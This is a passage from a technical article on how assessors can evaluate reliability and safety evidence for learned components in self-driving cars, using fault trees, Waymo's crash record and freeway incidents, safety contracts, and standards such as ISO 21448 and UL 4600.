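Butler and Finelli made the general case in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They examined three approaches. Testing the finished program as a black box takes too long. Models that predict reliability from the history of faults found and repaired also need impractical amounts of testing at such low failure rates. The third approach is to run several independently written programs and take a vote on their outputs. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours should rarely fail together if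 their failures are unrelated, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Checking that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

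A safety argument for rare failures is still possible, but these results mean that engineers have to divide the requirement into parts they can test or prove. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) recommends a structured search for hazards, followed by a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard. Engineers can then derive a tolerable failure rate for the learned component from the tolerable rate for the whole system.

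For the braking car, an invented calculation could go like this.

1. The car may hit a stationary obstacle at most once in 100 million hours.
2. Driving records show that it has to brake fully for an obstacle once in 100 hours, so it may fail on one such approach in a million.
3. The engineers allocate half of these failures to the network, which may therefore cause one in 2 million approaches to fail. Demonstrating this directly takes about 6 million clean approaches.
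4. They add a radar fallback that catches 99% of the network's dangerous errors. The network may now make such an error on one approach in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 clean approaches to demonstrate.

At two minutes each, 60,000 staged approaches take 2,000 hours. The reduction from 300 million hours comes from testing only the moments that matter and from relying on a second component, and each step needs its own evidence. The staged approaches have to resemble real ones. To support the 99% figure, the fallback has to catch all of about 300 dangerous errors by the network. Those errors have to come from the current network, because retraining can change the share that a monitor catches. If the tests support each figure with 95% confidence, both figures are correct with at least 90% confidence.

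The other half of the permitted failures has to cover everything else, including the brakes. If a proof shows that the controller always commands braking at 50 metres or less, and the proof matches the software in the car, then none of this half has to be set aside for the controller failing to command braking at those distances.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and compared its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

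| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. Even at the upper 95% confidence limit, Waymo's rate would be about 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, counting 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, by Jacobs, gives the study's rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human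 drivers.

This is strong evidence that the fleet has been safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates, but much weaker evidence about a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, less than 4% of the 300 million. The upper limit for serious crashes is then about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 70 times the hardware target. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, which counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

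The crash record also cannot certify a contract for one component, because crashes depend on the whole vehicle and everyone around it. A network could exceed its error limit thousands of times without a crash because the road was clear, another sensor was right or another driver stopped. It could also meet its contract on a drive that ends in a crash for some other reason. Remote staff can help Waymo's cars when they have problems, so the crash count does not depend on the software alone.

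The software also changes. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. If a new version has driven 5 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate is 0.6 per million miles, almost three times the human rate. Without evidence from earlier versions, it would need about 14 million such miles to show that it is better than human drivers on this measure.

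An average can hide weaknesses in particular situations. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes (88 compared with an expected 169). Front-to-rear crashes are closest to the braking example, although the total does not separate cars that Waymo hit from cars that hit Waymo. The human figures leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Jacobs reports that the IIHS study found a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark.

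Fleet driving can support a component's contract if the company records the right data. For each approach to an obstacle, the braking car's makers would need the network's estimates and version, the conditions, and a later measurement of the true distance. Ordinary driving also shows how often the car meets an obstacle, which is an input to the fault tree. Waymo uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and uses its crash comparison afterwards to check its process.

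### Conditions missing from the contract

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

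Similar incidents had happened in the spring. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because the software had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a later recall filing that lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury, so they did not raise the injury rates.

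The public accounts do not establish the technical cause, which could be a missing requirement, an error in perception or a bad decision based on correct perception. More important for an assessor, a hazard can recur for months without affecting the crash statistics.

The braking car's contracts could miss such a hazard. Suppose cones close the lane by directing traffic to the left, and the first construction worker is 300 metres further on. The network correctly reports no obstacle within 50 metres, the controller correctly does not brake, and the car drives into the closure even though every contract holds. The contracts have no variable for a closed lane, so they cannot include a rule against entering one. Mining more drives would not help unless somebody added that variable.

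Sometimes the variable exists, but the requirement ignores its earlier values. AutoSpies describes a second recall filing about a crash in May 2026. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A rule such as "do not move while a visible officer is signalling stop" would permit that move, because the officer was no longer visible. A safer rule would keep the car stopped until an officer signals it to go or there is other good evidence that the order has ended. Temporal logic can express this rule with "until", but only if the person writing the requirement thinks to include it.

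Developers cannot list every condition, but they can reduce the gap. They can ask road workers, police officers and safety engineers to list hazards before looking at the logs. They can count every entry into a closed lane as a failure, even if nobody was hurt. They can also restrict the operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo did when it stopped freeway rides, if the car can reliably recognize and obey the restriction.

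Engineers can estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose they record the most unusual feature of each of 10,000 drives, and 40 features appear exactly once. By Good-Turing estimation, the chance that the next drive's most unusual feature is not yet on the list is about 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. This estimate applies only to the same mix of roads and to features that the engineers would notice.

A condition can also be on the list with almost no data behind it. *CUBICS* had only one truck on a foggy night in its 10,000 road images, and the detector missed it. The estimated detection rate was still 33%, mostly because the calculation started from an assumed rate of 50%. The same formula would give 7% if the assumed rate were 10%, and 60% if it were 90%. An assessor should treat this condition as untested, even though the rate for all trucks was a well-supported 66%.

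After a failure, developers need evidence that the repair worked. If the car used to enter one in every 1,000 closures it met, it has to handle about 3,000 without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Only encounters with closures count toward that total, however many miles or weeks the car drives without an incident. Developers can reach 3,000 sooner by staging closures, but staged closures may not resemble real ones.

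### Errors in the evidence

Even when tests cover all the right variables, their results can mislead if the conditions of use differ from those of the test, a problem called distribution shift. In the simulated navigation task of Peper and colleagues, the success rate was 50.5% with a constant error of 2.45 units in the estimates of the target's position, but only 2.5% with an error of 3.00 units. Since a moderate further shift can turn a mediocre result into almost certain failure, good results in one city are weak evidence about performance in another. The remedy is to collect a new sample in each place before the car operates there, and to set the pass mark in advance. About 300 approaches without a failure are enough to claim a 99% success rate with 95% confidence, but not to support the much lower failure rate in the fault tree.

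Simulators add their own errors. The braking car's makers can stage the same approaches on a test track and in simulation, then compare the network's estimates. If the overestimate on the track is up to 0.8 metres larger than in simulation, they should lower the limit for simulated tests from 4.7 metres to 3.9. This correction works only if the difference is no larger in scenes they did not stage, such as those with glare or heavy rain.

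Wrong labels can hide failures. If the process that checks the recordings misses 30% of the network's violations, the upper limit on the failure rate after n approaches with no reported violation is about 4.3/n instead of 3/n. Developers can measure the share of violations missed by secretly adding recordings with known violations and counting how many the process finds. The added recordings have to include difficult cases, because checkers may find a 20-metre error much more easily than a 5-metre one.

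Correlated failures are the most serious problem for a calculation that multiplies probabilities. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss one obstacle in 100 million. If 5% of the camera's misses come from a cause that also blinds the radar, such as heavy snow, both will miss about one in 200,000, which is 500 times as many. Engineers should therefore look for shared causes, including power supplies, training data and software, and test the two sensors together under each of them.

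Correlation also reduces the evidence in a fleet's record. The three Waymo cars at Burlingame entered the same closure on the same day, so an analyst should not count their entries as three independent trials.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case connects the contracts to the hazards of the actual vehicle. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, explain why a contract cannot do this alone, using the example of a program that estimates the fuel level in a heavy truck. The program has neither mass nor energy, so it cannot hurt anyone directly. But a wrong estimate can mislead the driver into running out of fuel, and some large vehicles become hard to control without engine power. The same error might not matter in a different system.

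A supplier that writes a safety contract before knowing the vehicle therefore has to guess what the vehicle will need. Even if all the contract's stated assumptions hold, the buyer has to repeat the hazard analysis for its own vehicle, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. Graydon and Bate cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as an accident to which unrecorded assumptions contributed. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which had a different flight path. A value for sideways speed that had always fitted into the available memory became too large, and the rocket was lost.

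A stated assumption can also fail in use. After Miao and colleagues corrected the estimates, 12 simulated drives were still unsafe, and all 12 included states that the proof did not cover. The safety case has to describe what happens when an assumption fails, for example that a monitor detects the problem and a fallback stops the car.

Graydon and Bate propose adding two fields to each contract, one for the confidence in the guarantee and one for whether the guarantee is confirmed or still a design target. An entry for the braking car's network could look like this:

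| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Daylight, dry weather, clean lens, speed of at most 20 m/s, network version 12 on the production chip |
| Guarantee | Overestimates of at most 4.7 m throughout at least 99.9% of approaches |
| Confidence | 95%, from 3,000 independent approaches without a violation |
| Status | Confirmed for the test region, design target elsewhere |

The assumption includes the car's chip because a network may behave differently after engineers convert it to run faster on that chip, so results from the original version are not enough. Similarly, when engineers compile a program for a different processor, they have to repeat its functional tests, because the compiler or its settings may introduce faults. They can keep other evidence, such as a review showing that the test plan covers every requirement.

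Confidence is hard to express in a single number. Many industries use safety integrity levels, which prescribe stricter methods for more dangerous functions, but Graydon and Bate find no evidence that two components at one level add up to a system at the next level. Another method is to count how many threats to a claim the developers have dealt with. Dealing with three out of four known threats means little if nobody knows whether there are others. An assessor should therefore look at the evidence behind each number or level, and should be especially careful with failure rates that come from expert opinion.

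Dong and colleagues add the operational profile, an estimate of how often the component will receive each kind of input. They combine it with the estimated chance of an error around each kind of input to calculate the chance of an error on a random input in use. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on 0.01% of daytime approaches and 2% of those at dusk. If 5% of approaches are at dusk, the overall error rate is 0.11%. For a buyer who makes 30% of approaches at dusk, the same network's error rate is 0.61%. The safety case therefore has to justify the profile as well as the error rates.

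It also has to justify the rate it treats as tolerable. Dong and colleagues suggest, as one principle, that the new system should be at least as safe as the human drivers or conventional system it replaces. Sataua reports Reimer's view that robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand. Neither a contract nor a mining algorithm can determine what rate is tolerable.

### What the standards ask for

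Three documents are directly relevant to learned components in cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when fog degrades a camera's image. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products.

| Document | On specifications | On data |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Treat an inadequate specification as a possible cause of harm, and identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour | Test known dangerous scenarios, look for unknown ones, and continue to monitor for them in operation |
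| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle | Set requirements for the data sets, check the data against them, and maintain the data over the system's life |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | Build a safety case that covers the ODD, the learned components and the foreseeable hazards | Justify the training and test data, and track measures in operation that could show a claim to be false |

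ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 don't require a formal contract or a mining algorithm, or set an error limit for an image network. A contract can still help a developer meet them. The derived limit of 4.7 metres is the kind of requirement that ISO/PAS 8800 asks for, and the tests of the mined bound are part of the evidence that the network meets it. For ISO 21448, the contract's assumption provides a starting list of conditions to investigate, but the developer also has to look for dangerous scenarios beyond that list. UL 4600 would require the developer to watch for signs that the safety argument is wrong, such as the number of times a car enters a closed lane, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

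Conformity with a standard leaves much of the technical judgement to the assessor. UL 4600, for example, does not prescribe a design or a pass mark, so two developers can both conform while one has much stronger evidence than the other.

### A checklist for the assessor

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The mined contract describes the component | New traces from the same version of the component | The tests reuse the traces from mining |
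| The contract is strict enough | Comparison with a requirement derived from the vehicle's hazards | The requirement's numbers come from the component |
| The assumption covers the intended use | A hazard analysis that matches each condition in the ODD with tests or an enforced exclusion | The only list of conditions comes from the logs |
| The guarantee holds with the stated probability | Enough independent approaches, with the number fixed in advance | The developer counts separate readings as independent approaches |
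| Dangerous failures are too rare to test for directly | A fault tree with evidence for every rate, including how often the danger arises | The calculation multiplies probabilities without examining shared causes |
| The fallback catches the component's errors | Tests on errors by the current version | The errors come from an earlier version or are artificial |
| Simulated results apply to the road | Matched tests on a track, with the difference subtracted from the limit | The developer compared only easy scenes |
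| The labels are reliable | Known violations hidden among the recordings, including small ones | Nobody has measured how many violations the checkers miss |
| The system is safe in a new region | A new sample from that region | The argument relies on an average from elsewhere |
| The developer has fixed a known problem | Enough error-free encounters with the condition that caused it | The evidence is total mileage or time without a complaint |
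| The fleet is safer than human drivers | Crash rates for comparable roads, with the uncertainty stated | The developer presents this as proof of a component's contract |
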